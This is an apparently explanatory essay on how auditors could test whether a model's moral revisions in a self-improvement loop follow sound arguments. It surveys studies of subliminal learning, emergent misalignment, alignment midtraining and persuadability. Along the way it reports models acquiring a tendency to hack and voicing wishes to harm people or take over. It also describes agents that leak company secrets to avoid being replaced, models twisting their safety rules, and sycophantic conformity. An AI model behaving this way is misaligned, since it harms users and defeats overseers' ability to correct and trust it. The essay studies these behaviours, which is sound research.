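In a training loop, the parents are the candidate answers to a question, and z can be how strongly an answer supports the new view, scored from 0 to 1. An answer's w is its share of the training set divided by its share of the candidates. Δz is the difference between an answer's score and the score of what the model writes after training on it. Cov(w, z) is positive if the judge tends to keep high-scoring answers. Gardner calls this covariance selection and the rest of the change transmission.

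For example, a model writes six answers that score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for the new view, an average of 0.5. The judge keeps the answers at 0.5 and 0.7. Each of them goes from a sixth of the candidates to half of the training set, so its w is 3, and w is 0 for the other four. The average w is always 1, which gives:

Cov(w, z) = average of (w × z) − average of z = (3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.7) ÷ 6 − 0.5 = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

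The covariance term is the average of the kept answers minus the average of all six. If the retrained model matches the kept answers, the transmission term is zero and the covariance is the whole change, as *The Price Equation Program* notes for the general case. The model's view then moves by +0.1. If the retrained model scores 0.57 instead of 0.6, the transmission term is −0.03.

This calculation does not include the arguments in the answers, so the predicted shift would be the same whether the answer at 0.7 contained a careful case for honesty or a platitude.

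Animal and plant breeders use a simpler formula, R = h²S (Houchmandzadeh, 2013, *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*). S is the average of the selected parents minus the average of all parents, R is the resulting change in the offspring, and h² is the heritability, the fraction of S that reaches the offspring. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 4 litres more milk than the herd average, and their daughters give 1 litre more, h² is 0.25. In the example with six answers, S is 0.1, so a heritability of 0.7 would give a shift of 0.07.

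Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so unlike the breeder's equation, it can't make a wrong prediction. Gardner reports that critics compare it to a footballer who explains that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He defends it as a definition of selection, not a forecast. Auditors could write a revision as selection plus transmission even if a good argument produced it, so being able to do this isn't evidence for the selection hypothesis.

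### Forecasting a loop from its first round

*Value Dynamics*, a project report from August 2026, describes experiments on whether selection can forecast changes in a real model. The five-week project used two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, and tested risk preference and insecure-code self-description, not moral views.

The experimenter first finetuned the models to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, and a judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred most. The experimenter then trained the model on those answers and measured its values again with separate prompts. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, the trained model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and the original model scored how insecure the answers were.

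The simplest rule predicts that the model's next value will equal the average of the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, its average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. A second rule estimates how far the kept answers will differ from the rest:

kept average − pool average ≈ spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. The six answers in the earlier example have a spread of 0.29, so an agreement of 0.35 would predict the shift of 0.1. The formula ignores what fraction of the answers the judge keeps. This matters little when the judge keeps two out of six, but the formula would predict much too small a shift if it kept one in fifty.

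Across 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual differences. Much of this fit is arithmetic, because the judge's preferences determine which answers it keeps. Forecasting the whole run is a harder test. Using only measurements from the first round, *Value Dynamics* predicted final values with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. With random noise added to the forecast, 89% of final values fell inside bands meant to contain 80%, so the bands were slightly too wide.

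Two interventions, each tested in a single experiment, also had the expected effects. In one run, the candidates had become too similar for the judge to choose between them, and adding answers from the original model made the value start changing again. In another, the value had climbed close to its maximum, and a judge that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the rise.

Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement during a run. As the model's answers change, the same judge may start to favour different qualities in them. For this reason, some runs that differed only in random seed went in opposite directions. The loops were short and trained the models only on the selected answers, not with the reinforcement learning that larger developers use.

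Auditors could still use the formula as a rough check on the doctor example. Version A rejected the lie 30% of the time. Counting each rejection as 1 and each approval as 0, the spread is √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46. With an agreement of 0.3, the model would reject the lie about 44% of the time after one round, 59% after two and 73% after three. The log records a rise to 65% in one round, which would take an agreement of about 0.76. If the auditors measured the judge's agreement at only 0.3, something other than selection among answers to this question must have contributed.

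### What the judge was selecting for

High agreement would show that the judge's choices favoured the new verdict, but not why. *From Toys to Games* describes a child's toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober used to illustrate the difference. Balls of several sizes and colours fall through a stack of platforms whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the base, but the toy selects them for their size.

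The two answers that the judge kept might be the only ones that argue from the patient's remaining choices. If so, the judge may have selected them for that argument, with the new verdict as a side effect. Alternatively, they might be the only two without a hedge. The shift is +0.1 either way, so a forecast based on verdicts can be accurate even if the judge chose every answer for its reasoning. The success of *Value Dynamics* therefore doesn't refute the view that reasons drive revisions.

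Biologists have the same difficulty with traits that animals inherit together. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, a study of red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, points out that the breeder's equation for one trait ignores selection on other traits that are genetically linked to it. The version for several traits separates direct from indirect selection, as *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* explains. With two traits, the change in the verdict would be:

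(variance of verdict × direct selection on verdict) + (covariance of verdict and argument × direct selection on argument)

If the judge's preferences depend only on the arguments, the first term is zero and the verdict changes only because good arguments happen to accompany it. Auditors could estimate both terms by regressing the judge's preferences on the verdict, the quality of the argument and the number of hedges. But if the well-argued answers are always the unhedged ones, no regression can separate the effect of argument quality from the effect of hedging, and the auditors have to vary the two independently.

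### Swapping the arguments

They could do that by swapping arguments between answers while leaving the verdicts alone. The answers must be on the same side, because an argument against the lie makes no sense under a verdict that allows it. In the example, the judge kept the answer at 0.7 and rejected the one at 1.0, and both favour the new view. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Exchange the arguments of the two answers. Keep each answer's verdict sentence, hedges and approximate length, and check that its score for the new view hasn't changed.
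2. Ask the judge to choose again from the six answers, in several orders.
3. Repeat this with hundreds of sets of answers on different moral questions.

If the judge now keeps the answers at 0.5 and 1.0, its preference followed the argument. The kept average rises to 0.75, and the predicted shift rises to +0.25. If it still keeps the answers at 0.5 and 0.7, it was responding to something else in the answers, and the predicted shift stays at +0.1. The spread is 0.29 in both cases, so only the judge's agreement with the new view can change.

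*The Silent Judge* (2025) used a similar design with labels in place of arguments. The researchers labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels. Judges consistently favoured the answer labelled 2025, and their written explanations never mentioned the date. They also preferred answers labelled as written by an expert.

The swap has to replace an argument with another argument, because adding any explanation can sway a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often, on average, when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Text written to persuade had about the same effect, a drop of 12.5 points. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often when given an explanation.

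The judge's choice is only half of the question, because the model may learn the verdict without the argument. The auditors would therefore also train two copies of version A on the same kept verdicts. One copy's texts argue from the patient's remaining choices, and the other's from the public's trust in doctors. If training passes on the arguments, the first copy should object less when the patient has no decisions left, and the second should not. The two halves can come out in four ways:

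| | Copies respond alike | Copies respond differently |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ignores the swap | Arguments played no part | Arguments shaped what the model learned but not which answers won |
| Judge follows the argument | Arguments decided which verdict won, but the model learned only the verdict | Arguments mattered at both stages |

In the lower left case, the revision has a good origin, since a better argument would have changed it. But the model doesn't hold its new view for that reason, and it will apply the view to patients the reason doesn't cover.

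### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

The swap experiment can detect only influences that pass through arguments or through the judge's choices. Models can also acquire a preference from texts that contain no argument and have no connection to the subject. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

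1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any response that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Finetune a "student", which is the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Some students pick up the preference and give answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" But the effect is fragile. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it was trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained small adapters but not when they updated all of the model's weights,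 and they concluded that it was an artifact of the adapters.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when updating all the weights of a very small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models that began from different random weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families. A self-improvement loop is closer to the same-model case, because each version trains on text from a closely related model.

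Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the preference. They measured how often each number began one of the teacher's lists, then built artificial lists with those frequencies and no other pattern. These lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in the smallest models and 5 to 36% in a larger family. A model can therefore prefer an animal partly because some numbers were slightly more common than others, which is not a reason to prefer it.

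The students in these studies mostly acquired preferences for things like animals and colours, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred a tendency to hack. Its students, trained on numbers from a teacher with that tendency, tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes of a game. Nobody in these studies tried to transfer a moral verdict. It is also unclear how precisely traits transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that because teachers always liked the thing in question, the experiments can't show whether students learn the liking or only the concept.

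In the doctor example, developers might tell version A to condemn comforting lies, have it write arithmetic exercises, and train the next version on them. If the next version condemned the lie more often, influence functions might correctly trace the change to the exercises, but the auditors would find no consideration there to assess. The revision would fail the first of the four conditions even if the new verdict was right.

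### Broad changes from narrow training

The emergent misalignment that Vaugrante and colleagues studied shows a similar gap between the training text and its effect. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they finetuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and found that its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The code contained no arguments for doing either. The model gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked as interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

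Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but not in most other models. Of 12 open models, two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs. In the runs where misalignment occurred, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before their other answers got worse, so stopping early often prevented it. Auditors could check whether version B's view of the lie changed only after the judge's scores had stopped rising, which would make overtraining a plausible cause.

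Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), even the size of these effects depends on which judge scores the answers and what cutoff it uses. The model's earlier training may be part of the explanation, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's activations before finetuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward.

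In one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments, however, insecure code did not have this effect when the training texts presented it as educational, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The code was flawed in both cases, but the educational context gave the assistant a legitimate purpose for writing it. So an innocent explanation was enough to prevent the change, even though no argument for harm had caused it. What a model learns from an example apparently depends on why the example seems to have been written.

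### The same answers with different explanations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this directly by changing the explanation and keeping the examples the same. A Model Spec is a document, like a constitution, that describes how a model should behave. Their method adds a stage of training on invented documents, such as memos and blog posts, that discuss the spec. This stage comes after general training and before the model learns from examples of good behaviour.

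In one demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were first trained on documents explaining an assistant's tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by the value of affordable things, and the other's by a preference for American culture. Both copies were then trained on identical chats in which the assistant stated the tastes. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The pattern held over four training runs. It was weaker in copies trained only on the documents.

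A calculation based on the cheese answers alone would predict the same result for both copies, because their examples and verdicts were the same. The difference came from how the models generalized, which would fall under the transmission term in Price's equation. This is the best evidence that an explanation can survive training and affect what a model does in new cases.

The cream cheese result is evidence that a model's views depend on the reasons given in training, but not that the model is sensitive to whether those reasons are good. Patriotism and thrift are equally weak grounds for liking cream cheese, and models adopted both. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents also had to explain the connection between the value and the behaviour, because it wasn't enough for the two to appear together in the training data.

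Li and colleagues also tried the method on agents that discover they may soon be replaced and have a chance to prevent it, for instance by leaking company secrets. Their spec gave reasons for accepting replacement, including how fear of termination can distort judgment. Training on both the documents and ordinary examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%.

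A further comparison separated the effect of explanations from that of added detail. Three specs contained the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third instead added subrules until it was as long as the second. With only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour overall, but explanations were better at preventing this misuse of the rules.

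### How long an explanation lasts

Li and colleagues studied only one kind of misconduct and did not test the method against reinforcement learning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested similar training under more pressure. Their models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. They first trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that shares work fairly, and others on documents about maximising profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice.

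When the aims later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit and repeated the training. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as much as before.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence too. In models that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% after training on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

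These results favour the selection hypothesis, at least when explanations and examples conflict. A judge biased towards firm wording might need to skew only a few per cent of the training examples to override everything version A had read about patients' choices. The model could still cite those choices, and its revision log would look the same.

Other studies also find that the effect of such documents can fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that it tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested a moral value, compassion for animals, and found that the advantage from their documents was gone after training on 5,000 unrelated samples. Baines and colleagues did only one training run for most of their conditions. Developers may also have better methods than the published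 ones.

Auditors could adapt the cheese experiment to test whether a moral reason survives a self-improvement loop. One copy of version A would train on documents saying that honesty matters because the patient still has choices to make, and another on documents saying that it protects public trust in doctors. Both would then train on the same short answers rejecting the lie, without reasons. The auditors would ask each copy about a patient who has no decisions left to make, first before the loop starts and then after every round. Suppose the first copy accepts the lie 30 percentage points more often than the second at the start, but only 3 points more often after four rounds. If both still reject the lie in the original case, the loop has preserved the verdict but not the reason behind it.

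## Whether sound arguments move a model more than unsound ones

A reason that survives training may still be a bad one, such as patriotism or thrift in the cream cheese experiment. A model that adopts every argument it is given passes the dependence test, so auditors also need the quality test, which compares the effects of sound and flawed arguments.

### Setting up the comparison

The cheapest way to run the quality test is to put the arguments in the prompt. An argument counts as sound here if its premises are plausible and support the verdict, even if they don't settle the question, so both sides of the doctor question can have one. Each sound argument needs a flawed twin:

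| | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Against the lie | The choices she still has to make depend on knowing the truth. | The choices she has already made depended on knowing the truth. |
| For the lie | The lie would spare her fear in the days she has left. | The lie would spare her the fear she felt last month. |

The flawed versions fail because a lie told today can't change the past. The auditors also ask the question with no argument, and with a bare claim such as "The doctor may not tell the lie." Two invented models might reject the lie this often:

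| Added to the question | Pliable model | Discerning model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Bare claim against the lie | 62% | 52% |
| Flawed argument against the lie | 74% | 54% |
| Sound argument against the lie | 77% | 75% |
| Bare claim for the lie | 38% | 48% |
| Flawed argument for the lie | 27% | 47% |
| Sound argument for the lie | 24% | 26% |

The sound arguments move both models by about 25 points, so the dependence test doesn't distinguish them. But replacing a flawed argument with a sound one makes a difference of only 3 points for the pliable model and 21 for the discerning one. With 400 answers per condition, the margin of error is 6 or 7 points. The results for bare claims show that almost half of the pliable model's movement comes from the stated opinion alone.

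Auditors need to compare sound and flawed arguments for the same side, and to do this for both sides of a question. If a test contains only a sound argument against telling a lie and a flawed one for it, a model that already leans towards honesty might accept the first and dismiss the second because of that leaning, which would look like good judgment. The arguments in a single pair could also differ by accident in something other than soundness, so the test needs dozens of pairs with several kinds of flaw.

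The sound and unsound versions of an argument should match in length, tone and number of hedges. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reports that models with only basic instructions handled short arguments best, and that an argument's place in the debate affected their performance. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), length was only weakly related to how much an argument changed a model's plausibility ratings, but arguments against an answer changed them more than arguments for it.

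People should deliberately write flaws into the unsound arguments, and other people should then find them without knowing which version is flawed. Models aren't reliable enough for this. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that earlier researchers had classed as strong or weak, and most of the models' ratings didn't consistently reflect the difference.

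An argument's persuasiveness is also a poor guide to its soundness. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranked 22 human and machine debaters who argued about British politics. The nine model configurations took the top nine places when people judged persuasiveness, but humans were much more competitive when software assessed the logic. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, but their arguments for the opposite positions tend to get higher quality ratings.

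### Endorsements without arguments

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured whether models follow good advice more readily than bad advice. They gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark with a label for the expected answer to each question. The models answered once without advice and again after a note that experts, or most respondents, favoured a particular option. Kim and Flanigan varied the strength of the note, its direction and the model's instructions, and collected 972,000 answers in this way. They then compared two rates:

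A = share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful note ÷ share of right answers abandoned after a misleading note

A model that filters advice well should have an A far above 1. These are the results for the strongest notes:

| Model | Factual: abandoned | Factual: corrected | Moral: abandoned | Moral: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4% | 48.3% | 68.2% | 62.4% |
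| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.3% | 20.8% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 36.0% | 39.7% |
| Average of all nine | 31.8% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 36.8% |

A averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. More capable models were more selective about facts but not about morals.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning made the models more likely to follow both good and bad advice. On moral questions, they abandoned 50.7% of right answers and corrected 51.0% of wrong ones. Telling them not to conform to outside consensus without evidence lowered these rates to 16.3% and 17.2%. Kim and Flanigan also had a model classify 500 explanations written by models that had given in to bad advice. In 81.6% of the explanations on moral questions, the model had worked the advice into its reasoning. For example, one model argued that staying up late to help a boss is commonly accepted and therefore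 morally acceptable.

The moral result has a serious weakness because, before any advice, the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random groups, and it will abandon both at about the same rate, giving an A near 1, however well it weighs advice.

The 50.3% is itself suspicious. Even on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, their answers matched the labels only about 51% of the time. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested other models on 500 questions selected from the same benchmark. Those models matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 78.5 to 88.9% of the questions. The questions and labels weren't identical, but the gap is large enough that the two-option format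 may have caused it. For instance, models that usually picked option A would agree with one another and still score 50%, because A was the right answer half the time.

The experiment is better evidence of how much an endorsement alone can change a model's answers. The notes contained no arguments, so they correspond to the bare claims in the quality test. GPT-4o-mini changed about two-thirds of its moral answers after reading them, which leaves little room for a sound argument to change more answers than a flawed one.

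Making a model harder to persuade wouldn't necessarily make it better at telling good arguments from bad ones. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that several models that readily gave up right answers about images were also easy to correct, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro were stable but "largely uncorrectable". *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. This resistance helps an auditor only if it is stronger against bad arguments than against good ones.

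### Selective for other reasons

Models respond more to some attempts at persuasion than to others, but often because of features other than soundness. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale, then argued for a different position. When that position was one or two points from a model's own answer, the model typically closed 30 to 50% of the gap. When it was four or more points away, the model closed 7 to 24%.

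To check whether arguments for distant positions were simply worse, Wang and Koch had a model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity without telling it the distance. Adjusting for these ratings and a few other features of the text changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19%. A test of argument quality should therefore compare good and bad arguments for positions equally far from the model's own. Quality may still have had an effect in this study, since nobody had written good and bad arguments for the same position.

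Models also responded to whose view they were told it was. When the prompt presented a position GPT-4o had not favoured as the model's own previous answer, it adopted that position in 91% of cases, compared with 44% when the position was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. The effect was much smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4, the gap between its own view and another AI's was 5 percentage points. In a self-improvement loop, a model may read its predecessor's conclusions as its own, so auditors should present the arguments without saying whose they are.

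Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made persuasive additions to everyday dilemmas, which changed 10.0 to 12.1% of models' verdicts. Models blamed narrators more when the narrators criticised themselves, and attempts at self-justification tended to backfire. People also find admissions more credible than excuses, which is reasonable. But a model could respond to a speaker's credibility without being able to spot a bad argument.

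Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, came closer to testing bad arguments, although on factual questions. They wrote 19,492 fallacious arguments of ten kinds for wrong answers to 1,952 questions. A model was given these arguments only if it first answered the question correctly and then did not accept the false claim when it was stated without an argument. It then faced at most three rounds of argument. This screening is a good way to separate the influence of an argument from that of its conclusion.

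Llama-3.1-405B avoided the wrong answer 77.2% of the time on average, compared with 59.8% for the 8B version. But the larger model avoided it only 29.4% of the time when the argument used a word in two different senses. GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority in 39.2% of cases on one set of questions. Huang and colleagues also found that models often changed their verdicts after appeals to authority in their moral experiments.

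Shen and colleagues tested older models. They included no sound arguments, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score. Because their arguments also relied on invented facts, a model that accepted an argument may have believed a false premise rather than failed to notice a bad inference. None of these experiments compared matched sound and flawed arguments on moral questions, so they can't provide a value for the quality test.

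### A model that learns from its own best arguments

If models don't reliably weigh arguments, training them to argue better might improve their judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemma-4 4B, a small open model.

They first had a larger model extract 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translate each into logical statements: a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A program called a solver then checked three things:

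- P and D₁ can both hold.
- P and D₂ can both hold.
- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all hold.

In one dilemma, the uncle of a starving child has no legal way to get food. One duty requires him to steal bread and another forbids it, so he can't satisfy both. The 156 dilemmas that passed became 780 prompts because the model had to argue each one from five ethical theories. The solver could confirm that the duties conflicted, but it couldn't determine which mattered more.

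For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers and then judged all 28 possible pairs in both orders. Its instructions listed 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises are relevant and whether the argument answers likely objections. They also told it not to be swayed by length or by style beyond what those aspects required. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers then estimated a strength s for each answer:

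P(answer i beats answer j) = e^sᵢ ÷ (e^sᵢ + ν × e^sⱼ), with ν greater than 1

The factor ν allows for ties. If it were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie the other third. Training subtracted a penalty from an answer's score for being longer than the other answers, then made the answer more likely if its score exceeded the average of the other seven. The updates applied only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning before it.

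The untrained model seemed good enough to use as the judge. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it agreed with human ratings in 78.5% of the cases where it had a stable preference. Agreement rose from 55.0% when people barely preferred one argument to 93.3% when they strongly did. A model about seven times larger reached 80.4% overall and left 10.7% of pairs undecided, compared with 33.5% for the smaller judge. The human ratings came from crowd workers, who may reward polish as well as sound reasoning.

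Training then led the model to state obligations more often and explain them less. "Must" and "should" became 24 to 49% more common, depending on the ethical theory, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. The judge rewarded "must" and "should" more strongly than any other feature the researchers examined. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every theory except Kant's, so the model wasn't simply becoming dogmatic.

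To find out whether its moral judgment had improved, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used three benchmarks that played no part in training:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both points of view | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
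| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, and the order of the options affected it less than half as often as before. But it was still about as sycophantic, accepted more of users' assumptions, and did slightly worse on fables. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may rely on the easiest premise available, the one the user supplied.

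Order effects were also easy to reduce without training. With four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, the order changed the original model's verdict only 2.1% of the time, and the model's sycophancy fell to 26.8%. However, it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

Two variations of the training produced models that were about as consistent as the one from the main run and around 4 points more sycophantic. One variation replaced the novels with machine-written dilemmas. Most of the new style still appeared, so it didn't come from nineteenth-century fiction. The other also trained the model's thoughts, which recovered 2.1 points of fable accuracy but made the model accept the user's framing 5.8 points more often than after the main run.

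These results come from one small model, with one training run for each setup. The figures for framing also depend heavily on which model scores the answers. The small model scored its own answers for the table, whereas the larger model found framing acceptance in 54.3% of answers before training and 58.6% afterwards, so only the direction of the change is trustworthy. Because no run used a fixed outside judge, the experiment can't show whether self-judgment was the problem or whether any reward for argument quality would have had the same effect.

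Even so, the result shows that a revision log can be accurate without the model's judgment having improved. The developers of this model could truthfully have written "trained on the better-argued answers" and "resolved an inconsistency", even though its judgment was no better on these tests. An auditor reading such an entry should ask for evidence that the new verdicts hold up when a user supplies a false or slanted premise.

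### The same verdict on different grounds

A model's agreement with people can mislead an auditor in a similar way. The three frontier models that Machidon and colleagues tested matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of verdicts, but often gave different reasons. In one question, someone says that a driver ought to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

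More generally, annotators assessing excuses most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). These percentages seem to cover all the questions about excuses, including those on which the verdicts differed. Annotators also disagreed about which principles were at stake. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap between annotators was 0.265 for these questions, not much above the 0.235 between annotators and models.

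The model's stated reasons may not be its real ones either, but auditors can test them. Suppose the driver instead says, "No because I bought this car." This excuse is still irrelevant, but it no longer involves anything immoral. A model that rejected the original excuse because of the theft should be more willing to accept this one, while a model that rejected it as irrelevant should reject this one too.

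### What a responsive loop would do

A model could weigh arguments well in a prompt and still be trained in a loop where their quality has no effect, because the loop's judge determines what the model learns. To test the whole loop, auditors could run it twice from version A on the same dilemmas. In the first run, the candidate answers for one side of each dilemma contain sound arguments and those for the other side contain flawed ones. In the second run, the auditors swap which side gets the sound arguments. In both runs, the two sides have the same number of answers, matched for length and firmness.

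If the loop responds to argument quality, each view should move towards whichever side has the sound arguments. Version A rejects the doctor's lie 30% of the time. Suppose that rate ends at 65% when the case against the lie is sound, and at 25% when the case for it is sound. Argument quality then accounts for a difference of 40 points. If the rate ends at 65% both times, the loop would have produced the revision regardless of argument quality. A run with flawed arguments on both sides should leave the rate near 30%.

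Before starting, auditors should decide what average difference between the effects of sound and unsound arguments they would accept as evidence, perhaps 10 points across 100 dilemmas. The difference should appear for verdicts on both sides, exceed the variation between repeated runs with different random seeds, and hold for kinds of flaw the developers never used in training.

Auditors should also repeat the prompt test after every round, because a self-improvement loop can weaken the ability it relies on. In the study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the trained judge agreed with people as often as before when it had a stable preference, but it left 47.3% of pairs undecided, up from 33.5%. If the gap between sound and flawed arguments shrinks from 21 points to 5 over several rounds, a good result from the first round is weak evidence about the latest revision.
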